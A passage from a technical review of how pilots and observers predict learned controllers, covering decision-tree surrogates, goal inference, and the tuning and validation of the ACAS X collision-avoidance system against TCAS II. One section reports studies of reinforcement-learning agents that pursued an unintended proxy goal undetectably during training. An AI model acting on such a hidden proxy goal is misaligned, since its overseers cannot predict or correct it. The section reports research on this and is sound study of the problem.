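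Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by a human expert (p = 0.455), but this is limited evidence that the two are equally good. The test depends on the cases in which a person was right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. There were only 16 such cases, and the p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. Even a split of 12 to 4 would not have been significant.

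Another limitation is that the method produces an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. In the search-and-rescue game, the trees matched the policies in 83 to 100 per cent of situations, so for some policies the user would get no explanation about one time in six. The unexplained situations may well be the ones that an operator finds hardest to predict. The agents in the game also appear to have followed strategies that the researchers wrote by hand, such as exploring every room before clearing any rubble. A learned policy might not follow a strategy that is so easy to summarise.

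A route through the tree covers only the current decision, which limits what anyone can predict from it. In a separate test, GPT-4 predicted an agent's next action from explanations that GPT-4 itself had written. When a rubble-clearing agent was one step from its goal, the predictions were correct 40 per cent of the time with explanations based on the tree and 65 per cent of the time with explanations written without it. The route showed how the agent would reach its goal but almost nothing about what it would do afterwards. Similarly, an explanation of why a controller is levelling off may not help a pilot predict the turn that follows.

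Language models can also add false details, and participants could not reliably spot them. Participants predicted much better with tree-based explanations than with ones written from examples, but rated them no more helpful. A pilot's approval would therefore be a poor test of such a system.

### Stating the errors, or flying the tree

These results support a serious objection to surrogates, which is that a tree small enough to read is wrong where accuracy matters, and making it faithful makes it too large to read. The half-cheetah tree needed thousands of nodes to come close to the network's score. Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 simplified policies and found that they nearly always matched the network's score on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games.

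Simplifying a tree can also make it perform much worse. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* starts with "soft" trees, which blend the answers from several branches. The best one scored 97.9 on Lunar Lander, but −88 after the researchers converted it into an ordinary tree that follows one branch at a time.

Ordinary testing can miss differences between a tree and the network it describes. Bastani and colleagues distilled a tree of only 31 nodes from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. Both played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that checks all possible cases then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not make this mistake, so someone who had learned the tree would have wrongly predicted that the network would miss.

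One response is to publish the tree's errors along with it. Suppose a tree has 95 per cent fidelity, and nine-tenths of its errors occur in encounters with a turning aircraft, which make up 6 per cent of situations. The tree then matches the network only 25 per cent of the time in those encounters, but about 99.5 per cent of the time elsewhere. Outside the turning encounters, its chance of matching the network for 100 steps is about 59 per cent, even if the remaining errors are independent, compared with 0.6 per cent at the overall fidelity. A pilot who knows about this exception is much better off than one who knows only the tree.

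The aircraft could also run the tree and the network together and switch on a light whenever their outputs differ. The pilot would then know to stop relying on the tree, but not what the network was about to do. The light would come on only after the outputs had begun to differ, unless the system simulated the next few seconds. If the tree's errors are scattered over many small regions, no short warning can describe them. None of the studies above tested whether people can use a surrogate that comes with a list of its errors.

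The other reply is to use the tree as the controller in place of the network. The description is then exact, because it is the controller, and the question is how much performance is lost. Saulières counts 17 papers that fit a tree to an existing policy and ten that train a tree as the policy itself. A short readable program can also serve as the controller. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a trained network to guide the search for such a program, which then drove a simulated racing car. The program could drive more smoothly than the network and adapted more easily to tracks not used in training.

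A small decision tree can perform almost as well as a neural network. In a lane-keeping task in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, a tree with 16 leaves and two inputs in each rule scored 459, compared with 478 for a network with 69,377 parameters. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports trees that match the networks they came from and that people can edit. The questions in these trees combine several inputs, which keeps the trees smaller but makes each question harder to answer.

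Engineers can also check and repair a tree more easily than a network. Bastani and colleagues fixed the Pong tree by adding one question at the top, then proved that the new version never loses. On the Atari version of the game, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, which took less than three seconds for each situation. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and had not finished after an hour in a fifth situation. A cockpit could display how far the inputs can change before the controller changes its advice.

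A tree with linear rules at its leaves is much like an autopilot with modes. Each leaf applies one fixed rule, and the tree's questions determine when to switch to another leaf. A display could name the active leaf, and designers could use Rushby's method to compare the tree with pilots' beliefs about it. Sixteen leaves is fewer than the about 25 modes that pilots of a typical transport aircraft learn. But the training algorithm chooses the boundaries between leaves to maximise reward, not to match distinctions that pilots make. The tree may also switch leaves far more often than an autopilot changes modes, and pilots already miss many mode changes.

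## Studies of how people attribute goals to learned agents

Even a decision tree with sixteen leaves is a lot to remember. People often describe something complicated much more briefly, by giving it a goal. For example, "It wants to get to the exit" applies wherever an agent is in a building. Observers readily describe learned agents this way, but they may name the wrong goal, or name the right one and still not know what the agent will do next.

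### The intentional stance

The intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what it should, given those. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts from what a thing was built to do. A pilot who reads "altitude hold" and expects level flight is using the design stance. The design stance helps less with a learned controller, because nobody designed the rule it follows.

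The intentional stance is efficient because an observer can use one goal instead of a table of responses. In a maze 17 squares wide and nine high, a table of an agent's moves needs 153 entries, one for each square. An observer who knows the agent's destination and assumes that it takes a short route can work out nearly all of them. If someone moves a wall, many entries become wrong, but the observer can still make good predictions from the destination.

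*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) explains that the stance is more useful for some machines than for others. A thermostat can be described as wanting the room at 73 degrees and knowing that it cooled overnight, but a plain description of its mechanism predicts just as much. Dennett argued, however, that people have practically no way to predict a chess computer's moves without the stance. The three-unit altitude network described earlier is more like the thermostat, since its formula is short and exact. A large collision-avoidance network is probably more like the chess computer.

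Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that using the stance doesn't commit anyone to the view that machines have minds. People disagree about whether they do. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026), substantial shares of participants either believed that robots' mental states were real or were undecided. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that such opinions affect how well people predict robots' behavior. Cartoon viewers, for example, understand why Donald Duck is chasing the chipmunks who stole his popcorn, although they know that he has no mind.

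### Inferring a goal from a path

An agent that plans starts from a goal and works out its actions. An observer has to go the other way, from actions to goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Baker and colleagues model people as inferring an agent's goal by combining how likely each goal seemed beforehand with how likely the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. They assume that agents usually, but not always, choose efficient actions.

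Suppose a robot moves one square at a time across an open floor. Its goal is either A, four squares north of its starting point, or B, four squares north and four east. An observer considers the two goals equally likely at first, and assumes that a step that shortens the remaining route is nine times as likely as one that lengthens it. If the goal is A, only a step north shortens the route at the start, so its probability is 9/12, or 0.75. If the goal is B, steps north and east both shorten it, and each has a probability of 9/20, or 0.45. The robot goes north twice and then east twice.

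| Step | Probability of the step if the goal is A | Probability of the step if the goal is B | Probability that the goal is A, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| North | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| East | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| East | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

To predict the robot's next step, the observer multiplies each possible step's probability under each goal by the probability of that goal, then adds the results across goals. This gives 45 per cent for north and 43 per cent for east. The observer is now 95 per cent sure that the robot is going to B, but has little idea which way it will move next.

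People's judgements closely follow this kind of calculation. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people dots moving through mazes with three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. A version of the model in which goals can change correlated at 0.98 with people's average ratings. A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, did almost as well, at 0.97. It failed mainly on a few paths where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier ones were informative.

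In another of their experiments, 23 people saw up to four complete paths taken by an agent, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the earlier paths had all detoured through the same square, people expected the agent to go through it again. The predictions of a model that allowed for such intermediate goals correlated with people's answers at 0.97.

These figures measure how well the model matches people, not how well people predict a machine. The researchers drew the paths and told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. Participants therefore had good reason to assume the dots had a goal, while someone watching a trained network has to find out whether it has one.

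### How people explain robots

People seem to explain robots' behavior with the same tools they use to explain each other's, including reasons such as what the robot wanted or believed. De Graaf and Malle found this in 2019, according to Thellman and de Graaf in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*.

People sometimes credit a robot with mental abilities it doesn't have. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a robot by moving a ball while it looked away. Of these, 19 per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it, though robots arguably form beliefs only about their surroundings, not about what people are thinking.

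Asking people directly about robot minds gives unreliable answers. Thellman and Ziemke note that someone may describe a robot as if it had a mind and then deny that it has one. The 2022 review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, found that researchers vary considerably in how they describe and study the subject, which makes results hard to combine.

Most of this research doesn't test whether the explanations help people predict what an agent will do. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that the usefulness of the intentional stance for predicting robots was "largely unassessed". They recommended tests in which people predict what a robot will do when it has a false belief.

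Researchers may also be able to infer people's expectations from their actions. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019), 102 people steered a character past an agent that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed point or chased them. Before each set of trials, participants learned which kind of agent it was and had to predict one of its moves correctly. The routes they then chose gave a noisy indication of which kind they expected. In a flight simulator, a pilot's early control movements might similarly show which way the pilot expects the system to go.

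### Learning an objective from chosen examples

If people infer goals from behaviour, a designer can choose examples that make the goal clear. Huang, Held and colleagues tried this with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017). The car's objective was a weighted sum of features such as distance to another car, acceleration and turning. A passenger needs to know only roughly how the car trades one feature against another, not the weights themselves. Watching the car on an empty road reveals little about these trade-offs, because aggressive and cautious cars drive alike there.

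A program chose the examples from 21,216 traffic situations by modelling how a person's beliefs would change after each example. Participants watched the examples, then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations and rated their confidence each time. The analysis included 161 people.

One well-chosen example was enough for a perfect reasoner to rule out every other objective that the researchers considered. People shown only that example did significantly worse than people shown examples chosen using the best model of imperfect reasoning. Simply adding examples did not help, as the correlation between the number of examples and performance was only 0.03.

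Whether people had seen each of the car's strategies mattered more. When merging, for instance, the car sometimes sped up to get in front of another car and sometimes slowed down to go behind it. People who had seen only one of these tended to expect it every time, and they predicted the other worse than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues therefore counted the examples that showed the strategy the test called for and subtracted those that showed only the opposite one. This count correlated with performance at 0.83, but they defined it after noticing the pattern, so the figure probably overstates the effect.

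In a follow-up, the researchers also required the program to include every strategy in its examples. Participants who saw these examples did better than those who saw examples from randomly chosen situations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

These results suggest that people don't reason only from goals. Someone who had inferred how the car trades off safety and speed could have worked out that it would sometimes merge behind, but many participants seem to have just learned that the car cuts in. In pilot training, an instructor who shows a controller descending to avoid higher traffic should also show a case where it climbs.

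### A different goal that fits the training

An observer can also infer a goal that fits everything the agent has done and still be wrong. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles skilfully, so they seemed to be competently pursuing a goal, but it was not the one the designers had intended.

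Watching the agents in training would not have revealed this. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" predict the same steps on every training level, so under Bayes' rule those steps don't favour either explanation. An observer who starts out 95 per cent sure that the agent wants the coin should still be 95 per cent sure after a thousand levels. In practice, a thousand successes would probably make most people more confident.

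The same researchers trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined such a network with the cheese in other places. The agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so neither goal alone described its behavior. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. A person who only watches the agent does not have this kind of evidence.

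People may also attribute a goal to an agent that its reward does not include. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched recordings of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. One inference was that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. In a second study with 34 people, some thought that a robot arm pushing a box of medication was trying to place it safely for the patient, although the arm's reward depended on getting the box to its target. Pilots are trained to put safety first, so they might easily assume that a controller does too.

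### Habits without a goal

Some agents have no goal in any useful sense. The lake-crossing agent, for example, chose its moves using a stored number for each combination of square and move, and never planned a route. Observers nevertheless described it as thinking. One said that it had realised it could not use the first rows and "thinks whether he can take the third". Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may be reading deliberate strategy into such agents. The researchers probably encouraged this by asking what was going on in the agent's "brain". In the larger study, they replaced the game's human-like figure with robots but still asked people what goals the robot had.

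Programs that infer goals have the same difficulty. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers the desires, beliefs and destinations of simulated agents from their movements between 24 places. The model assumes that beliefs and desires produce the agents' behaviour. The paper acknowledges that if this assumption is false, the quantities the model tries to infer are not well defined.

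Suppose engineers train a collision-avoidance controller in simulated encounters where the other aircraft always comes from ahead or from the left. Turning right always works, so the controller may learn to turn right whenever another aircraft is close. A pilot who watches it would naturally conclude that it turns away from traffic. When an aircraft approaches from the right, the pilot would expect a left turn, but the controller would turn right, towards the other aircraft. The pilot would predict the controller better with the rule "it turns right when another aircraft is close" than with any goal, and the rule is just as easy to remember.

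One way to check for this is to compare how well different descriptions predict an agent's behaviour. A formal measure by MacDermott and colleagues rates an agent as more goal-directed when an assumed goal predicts its behaviour better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Rajcic and Søgaard that such measures work poorly when goals are vague or several agents interact. Both conditions apply to collision avoidance. A simpler check would be to test whether "it avoids traffic" predicts the controller's turns better than "it turns right" in encounters where the two descriptions predict different turns.

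### The right goal with different information

People may be right about an agent's goal but wrong about what information it has. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested whether people can keep track of what a robot perceives. In the study's videos, someone moved a ball from one container to another while a curtain hung in front of a robot. The robot then pointed to where the ball supposedly was. Eye trackers recorded which of the robot's arms people looked at before it moved. One group watched a robot that could apparently see through a black curtain, and another watched one that could not see through a transparent curtain.

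On the first trial, only 26 per cent of these looks were towards the correct arm; guessing would have given 50 per cent. People had assumed that the robot saw roughly what a human would see. By the fifth trial, 69 per cent of looks were correct. Many participants didn't look at either arm in time, so each percentage is based on only 20 to 26 looks. Participants may have learned only that this robot always pointed to the ball, or never did, without working out what it could see.

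In a separate experiment, 63 per cent of looks were correct when people were told about the robot's abilities in advance and 44 per cent when they were not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The information did make a significant difference for the robot that could see through a black curtain.

A pilot could make the same kind of mistake with an avoidance system that detects traffic only by transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's position. Knowing that the system is meant to avoid other aircraft, the pilot might expect it to react to a glider clearly visible through the windscreen, but it will not react if the glider has no transponder.

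Differences in what an agent has learned about cause and effect are even harder to detect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows the AI's objective and has complete records of the results. Treatment 1 succeeds for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. Among patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time.

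The AI then has to treat people whose blood pressure is good only because of another drug. The observer can't tell which treatment it will choose, though treatment 1 seems the obvious prediction. People with naturally good blood pressure may differ in other ways, and the AI could have learned either of two accounts of the disease that fit the records equally well. In one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent.

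In a case like this, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if two shares of patients add up to more than 1: those who would have good blood pressure and succeed with treatment 1, and those who would have good blood pressure and fail with treatment 0. Here the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so the observer can't rule it out. Neither share can be larger than the share of patients with good blood pressure, so the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of patients have it. The records are therefore least informative about rare conditions. Pilots are better placed than this observer because they know from physics what a climb or a descent will do.

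### "It wants to avoid the other aircraft"

Bellot and colleagues distinguish between ruling out at least one of an agent's options and ruling out all but one. In a collision encounter, knowing the agent's goal often lets a pilot rule out some options but not narrow them down to one.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other and will pass in 40 seconds, with the other aircraft 100 feet higher. The controller's goal is to have at least 600 feet of vertical separation when they pass. It can climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Ignoring the time needed to begin the manoeuvre, the separation depends on when it starts:

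| Start of manoeuvre (seconds before passing) | Separation after a descent (ft) | Separation after a climb (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 28 | 800 | 600 |
| 20 | 600 | 400 |
| 10 | 350 | 150 |

For the first 12 seconds, the controller can climb, descend or wait and still achieve its goal. For the next eight, it can only descend or wait, because a climb would no longer be enough. After that, it has to descend. An observer who thinks "it wants to avoid the other aircraft" can therefore predict that the controller will act, but not when in those 20 seconds or, during the first 12, in which direction. The timing depends on how heavily the controller penalises needless manoeuvres relative to the risk of acting late. In ACAS X, engineers set these penalties as numbers.

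In other encounters the goal does determine the direction, but it may not be the one a pilot expects. Suppose the other aircraft is 100 feet higher with 30 seconds to go, but is descending at 600 feet per minute. If it continues, it will be 200 feet below the pilot's present altitude when they pass. A descent would then leave 550 feet of separation and a climb would leave 950, so only a climb meets the goal. A pilot who expects the controller to move away from higher traffic would predict a descent. To predict the climb, the pilot has to do the arithmetic with both vertical speeds in a few seconds.

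Knowing the goal is more useful for recognising a failure. In the level encounter, a pilot who knows the 600-foot requirement also knows that the controller must act at least 20 seconds before the aircraft pass. If it has not acted by then, it may not have detected the other aircraft, or may be following a different rule from the one the pilot assumed.

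## Encounter simulations: how ACAS X was tuned to suit pilots and controllers

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA has funded since 2009. Engineers set the penalties that determine when the system acts, including some meant to avoid surprising pilots. They changed the policy to fit what pilots expect instead of teaching pilots to predict it.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses an optimised table and is not trained on data, but engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning could add similar penalties to the reward.

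### From written rules to a table of costs

ACAS Xa is the intended successor to TCAS II, which airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both give resolution advisories (instructions such as "climb" or "level off"), normally after a traffic alert that only points out the other aircraft.

TCAS II follows hand-written rules. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), TCAS II issues an advisory when another aircraft is close in altitude, or soon will be, and the time to closest approach falls below a threshold, which ranges from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at cruising altitude. It then projects a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

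Suppose an aircraft with TCAS II is flying level at about 8,000 feet towards another that is level and 100 feet higher. At this altitude the threshold is 25 seconds and the required separation is 350 feet. After the reaction time, a climb or descent would move the first aircraft about 460 feet before the two pass. A descent would leave 560 feet of separation and a climb 360, so TCAS II chooses a descent. Staying level would leave only 100 feet, so the advisory is to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

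A pilot could learn this much, but the full logic has many more rules, such as those for handling uncertain measurements and changing an advisory. EUROCONTROL's guide warns that the logic's complexity makes its exact behaviour difficult to predict in real time. The rules are also hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS II version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

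ACAS X replaces the rules with a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose results are partly random. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes this model. For vertical advisories, a situation *x* consists of five things: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the current advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose safe horizontal separation. The model gives the probability of each next situation, allowing for random manoeuvres by the other aircraft and for delay in the pilot's response. Engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

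A method called dynamic programming then calculates the total expected cost *J* of each action *a*:

*J*(*x*, *a*) = *c*(*x*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*) · min *J*(*y*, *b*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *y* comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best action *b* in that situation. The calculation works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet and fills in the table carried on board.

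In flight, the system checks the table about once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each action's costs in the table over a set of possible situations, weighted by their probability. It then adds costs for special conditions, such as one that discourages descents near the ground, and chooses the action with the lowest total. Two encounters that look the same on the pilot's traffic display can therefore lead to different advisories if the measurements are less certain in one of them.

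The optimal policy can also contradict common sense. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, the best action is to do nothing at first, although this looks like the most dangerous case. Waiting shows whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. The policy also gives no advisory in the last moments before a collision that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent.

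Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such tables using less memory, and others have developed methods to prove what these networks will do. That work is separate from ACAS Xa, which uses the table itself.

### What raising one cost does

Reversals, in which an advisory changes from "climb" to "descend" or vice versa, show how a penalty shapes the policy. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 for a first advisory. The other aircraft is level at almost the same altitude and equally likely to start climbing or descending within a few seconds.

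If the system advises a climb now and the other aircraft descends, the danger is over. If the other aircraft climbs too, the system reverses the advisory, which leaves a 0.4 per cent chance of a near collision. Continuing the climb would leave a 5 per cent chance, so reversing is better under either penalty below. If the system waits, it can choose the right direction the first time, but with less time left, the chance of a near collision is 0.6 per cent.

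| Expected cost | Advise a climb now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First advisory | 10 | 10 |
| Near collision | 20 | 60 |
| Reversal, if each costs 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Total** | **55** | **70** |
| Reversal, if each costs 100 | 50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **80** | **70** |

The system immediately advises a climb when the penalty for a reversal is 50 points, but waits when it is 100. The change affects this first decision, several seconds before any reversal could happen, because the system calculates backwards from later penalties. In this example, the higher penalty also raises the chance of a near collision from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Engineers therefore have to check safety again whenever they raise a penalty to suit pilots.

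### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of such adjustments over 15 months. After each round, they compared ACAS X with TCAS II in simulation and changed the costs wherever ACAS X had done worse. To measure safety, they generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. To measure how the system would affect pilots and controllers, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that a TCAS monitoring programme had recorded around busy airports.

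The developers of ACAS X used two main measures of pilot acceptability, both based on what pilots had said when TCAS was first developed. One was the number of reversals, which pilots find surprising and possibly confusing. The other was the number of altitude crossings, in which the advisory takes the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. A crossing can be the safest choice, but pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them or descend towards one below.

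The first version of ACAS X issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II and 54 per cent more crossings. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made it infinite for any further one. By the last round of tuning, crossings were 53 per cent below the TCAS II figure, and reversals were 68 per cent below it according to the text or 65 per cent according to the summary table.

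They also examined hundreds of encounters individually. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made that advisory unsafe. This comes closer to testing predictability than counting reversals does, because it requires each reversal to have a cause that the pilot might have seen.

In one of the encounters, the pilot's aircraft was descending to level off while another aircraft climbed and levelled off. TCAS II issued an instruction to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed it to a climb, and then weakened the climb to "level off". ACAS X alerted slightly later, with a single instruction to level off, which the pilot was about to do anyway.

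Early versions of ACAS X issued fewer advisories than TCAS II, but more of the disruptive kind that tell a pilot to climb or descend. Holland and colleagues therefore raised the general penalty for issuing an advisory and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised one. The final version issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive advisories than TCAS II and had a 59 per cent lower risk of a near collision. But 6 per cent more advisories later had to be strengthened, because ACAS X tends to start with the mildest one that is safe.

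The paper's abstract and summary table give the fall in the total number of advisories as 59 per cent, but its discussion of the last round gives 50. The higher figure fits the breakdown by operator, with falls of 62 per cent for major airlines, 64 for regional airlines and 52 for business jets. If these groups cover all the traffic, the overall fall can't be less than 52 per cent.

Both figures may be too favourable to ACAS X. The recorded encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably leave out cases in which only ACAS X would have issued an advisory.

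### The European validation

A later European study avoided this problem by including encounters in which either system issued an advisory. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares ACAS Xa with TCAS II in encounters from 12 million flight hours of European radar data. For safety, it uses generated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The main results were:

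| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Share of near-collision risk remaining if pilots follow advisories | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Share remaining if both aircraft have a system but one pilot ignores it | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Advisories in the radar encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that triggered a corrective advisory | 84 of 86 | 73 of 86 |
| Advisories against unequipped aircraft with a late or missing traffic alert | 71 | 104 |

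The first row shows a safety gain of 16 to 24 per cent, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite-navigation position. The second shows a gain of about 47 per cent. ACAS Xa did slightly worse than TCAS II between about 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots followed its advisories, although the remaining risk at those altitudes was below 0.5 per cent with either system.

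Advisories fell by about 60 per cent in the radar encounters and by about 45 per cent in generated ones. The largest fall, 86 per cent in the radar data, was in encounters where one aircraft levels off 1,000 feet from another. Such encounters are the main source of unwanted advisories in Europe, so this reduction should help controllers as well as pilots.

The fourth row is the most relevant to what pilots expect. The study counts an encounter as very close if, for example, two aircraft near an airport would pass within half a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. European acceptance criteria required a corrective advisory in at least 95 per cent of such encounters, because pilots would want one. TCAS II issued one in 97 per cent, but ACAS Xa did so in only 85 per cent. The missing advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations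 showed no harm to safety. Two working groups from the standards bodies accepted the result as part of a trade-off that brought fewer advisories and less collision risk.

Late traffic alerts matter because the alert prepares the pilot for an advisory. In the fifth row, a "late" alert comes less than about five seconds before the advisory. The increase in late alerts applies only to encounters with aircraft that have no collision-avoidance system. When both aircraft had one, the number of advisories with less than six seconds' warning fell from 187 to 66.

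Reversals show a similar split. Against unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa issued more than twice as many reversals as TCAS II in the radar data and 36.5 per cent more in generated encounters. When both aircraft were equipped, it issued about 80 per cent fewer in the generated encounters. The improvement Holland and colleagues found in US traffic may therefore not hold for every kind of encounter in Europe.

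EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa. It also recommended that training material warn pilots that some very close encounters will produce no advisory, and that a timely traffic alert will not always precede an advisory. Correcting these two expectations may help a pilot more than explaining how the table works.

### Approval and what changes for pilots

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has accepted ACAS X in its international standards since November 2022, under *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. A 2025 European Union regulation, in effect since 10 March 2025, allows either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on aeroplanes that must carry a collision avoidance system, which are those over 5,700 kilograms or with more than 19 passenger seats. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, stated in its draft that ACAS Xa was the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to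 TCAS II in European airspace.

The FAA issued a technical standard for ACAS Xa equipment in February 2020. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that US rules require on turbine aircraft over 15,000 kilograms or with more than 30 seats.

Although ACAS Xa had legal approval, EUROCONTROL wrote in April 2025 that it was unclear when the first aircraft equipped with it would fly in Europe. Some components still needed approval, and manufacturers' delivery dates were uncertain. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide had the older TCAS II.

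Most pilots who move to ACAS Xa will therefore have learned what to expect from TCAS II. In the European simulations using radar data, 1,376 encounters produced an advisory with TCAS II and 572 with ACAS Xa. A pilot who could predict TCAS II perfectly would thus have wrongly expected an advisory from ACAS Xa in at least 804 encounters. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, but a pilot in one of the very close encounters might lose seconds waiting for an instruction.

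EUROCONTROL's guide lists other differences. TCAS II waits at least five seconds before most reversals and ten before weakening an advisory, but ACAS Xa has no such limits. ACAS Xa can also advise crossing another aircraft's altitude from further away. When a pilot is already climbing fast enough, TCAS II announces "maintain vertical speed", while ACAS Xa announces "climb, climb". A pilot used to the older wording might take this as an instruction to climb faster.

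Pilots will recognize the displays and most of the spoken advisories, and the expected responses are the same. This makes the change easier, but it could also keep pilots from noticing that the policy behind the display is different.

### A simulated pilot is never surprised

All of these results depend on a model of the pilot. In the standard model that EUROCONTROL used, the pilot begins to respond five seconds after the first advisory, accelerates at a quarter of *g*, and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. After a second advisory, the delay is 2.5 seconds, even if it reverses the first. The delays don't depend on whether an advisory seems obvious or absurd, so the simulated pilot follows an instruction to cross towards another aircraft as readily as one to level off.

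The European study also simulated a pilot who ignores every advisory, but not one who hesitates out of surprise. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), from a European air traffic research programme, mentions a "typical" pilot model that reflects the wider range of responses seen in practice. Such a model would make simulated delays more realistic, but responses to TCAS II can't show how pilots will react when a different system gives an advisory they didn't expect, or gives none.

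TCAS II provides an example of pilot error that the standard model misses. An earlier version used the words "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL's guide cites a study that found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". Those pilots misunderstood an instruction rather than failing to predict one, but the standard model includes neither mistake.

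The simulations can therefore show that tuning removed many potential surprises. Only trials with human pilots can show whether pilots would foresee the advisories that remain, and how much a surprise would slow their response.

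## Simulator studies of pilots and controllers receiving computed advice

Between 2019 and 2023, NASA tested two other members of the ACAS X family with human pilots: ACAS Xu, for large uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS Xr, for helicopters and electric air taxis. Unlike the airliner version, both can advise a pilot to turn, or to turn and climb at once. The trials recorded how quickly pilots responded and whether they obeyed, but the reports include no measure of whether pilots anticipated the advice. The best clues are the reasons pilots gave for disobeying, since a pilot who ignores "descend" because the ground is too close may still have predicted it, while one who ignores it out of surprise needs a better mental model.

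### Remote pilots and changing headings

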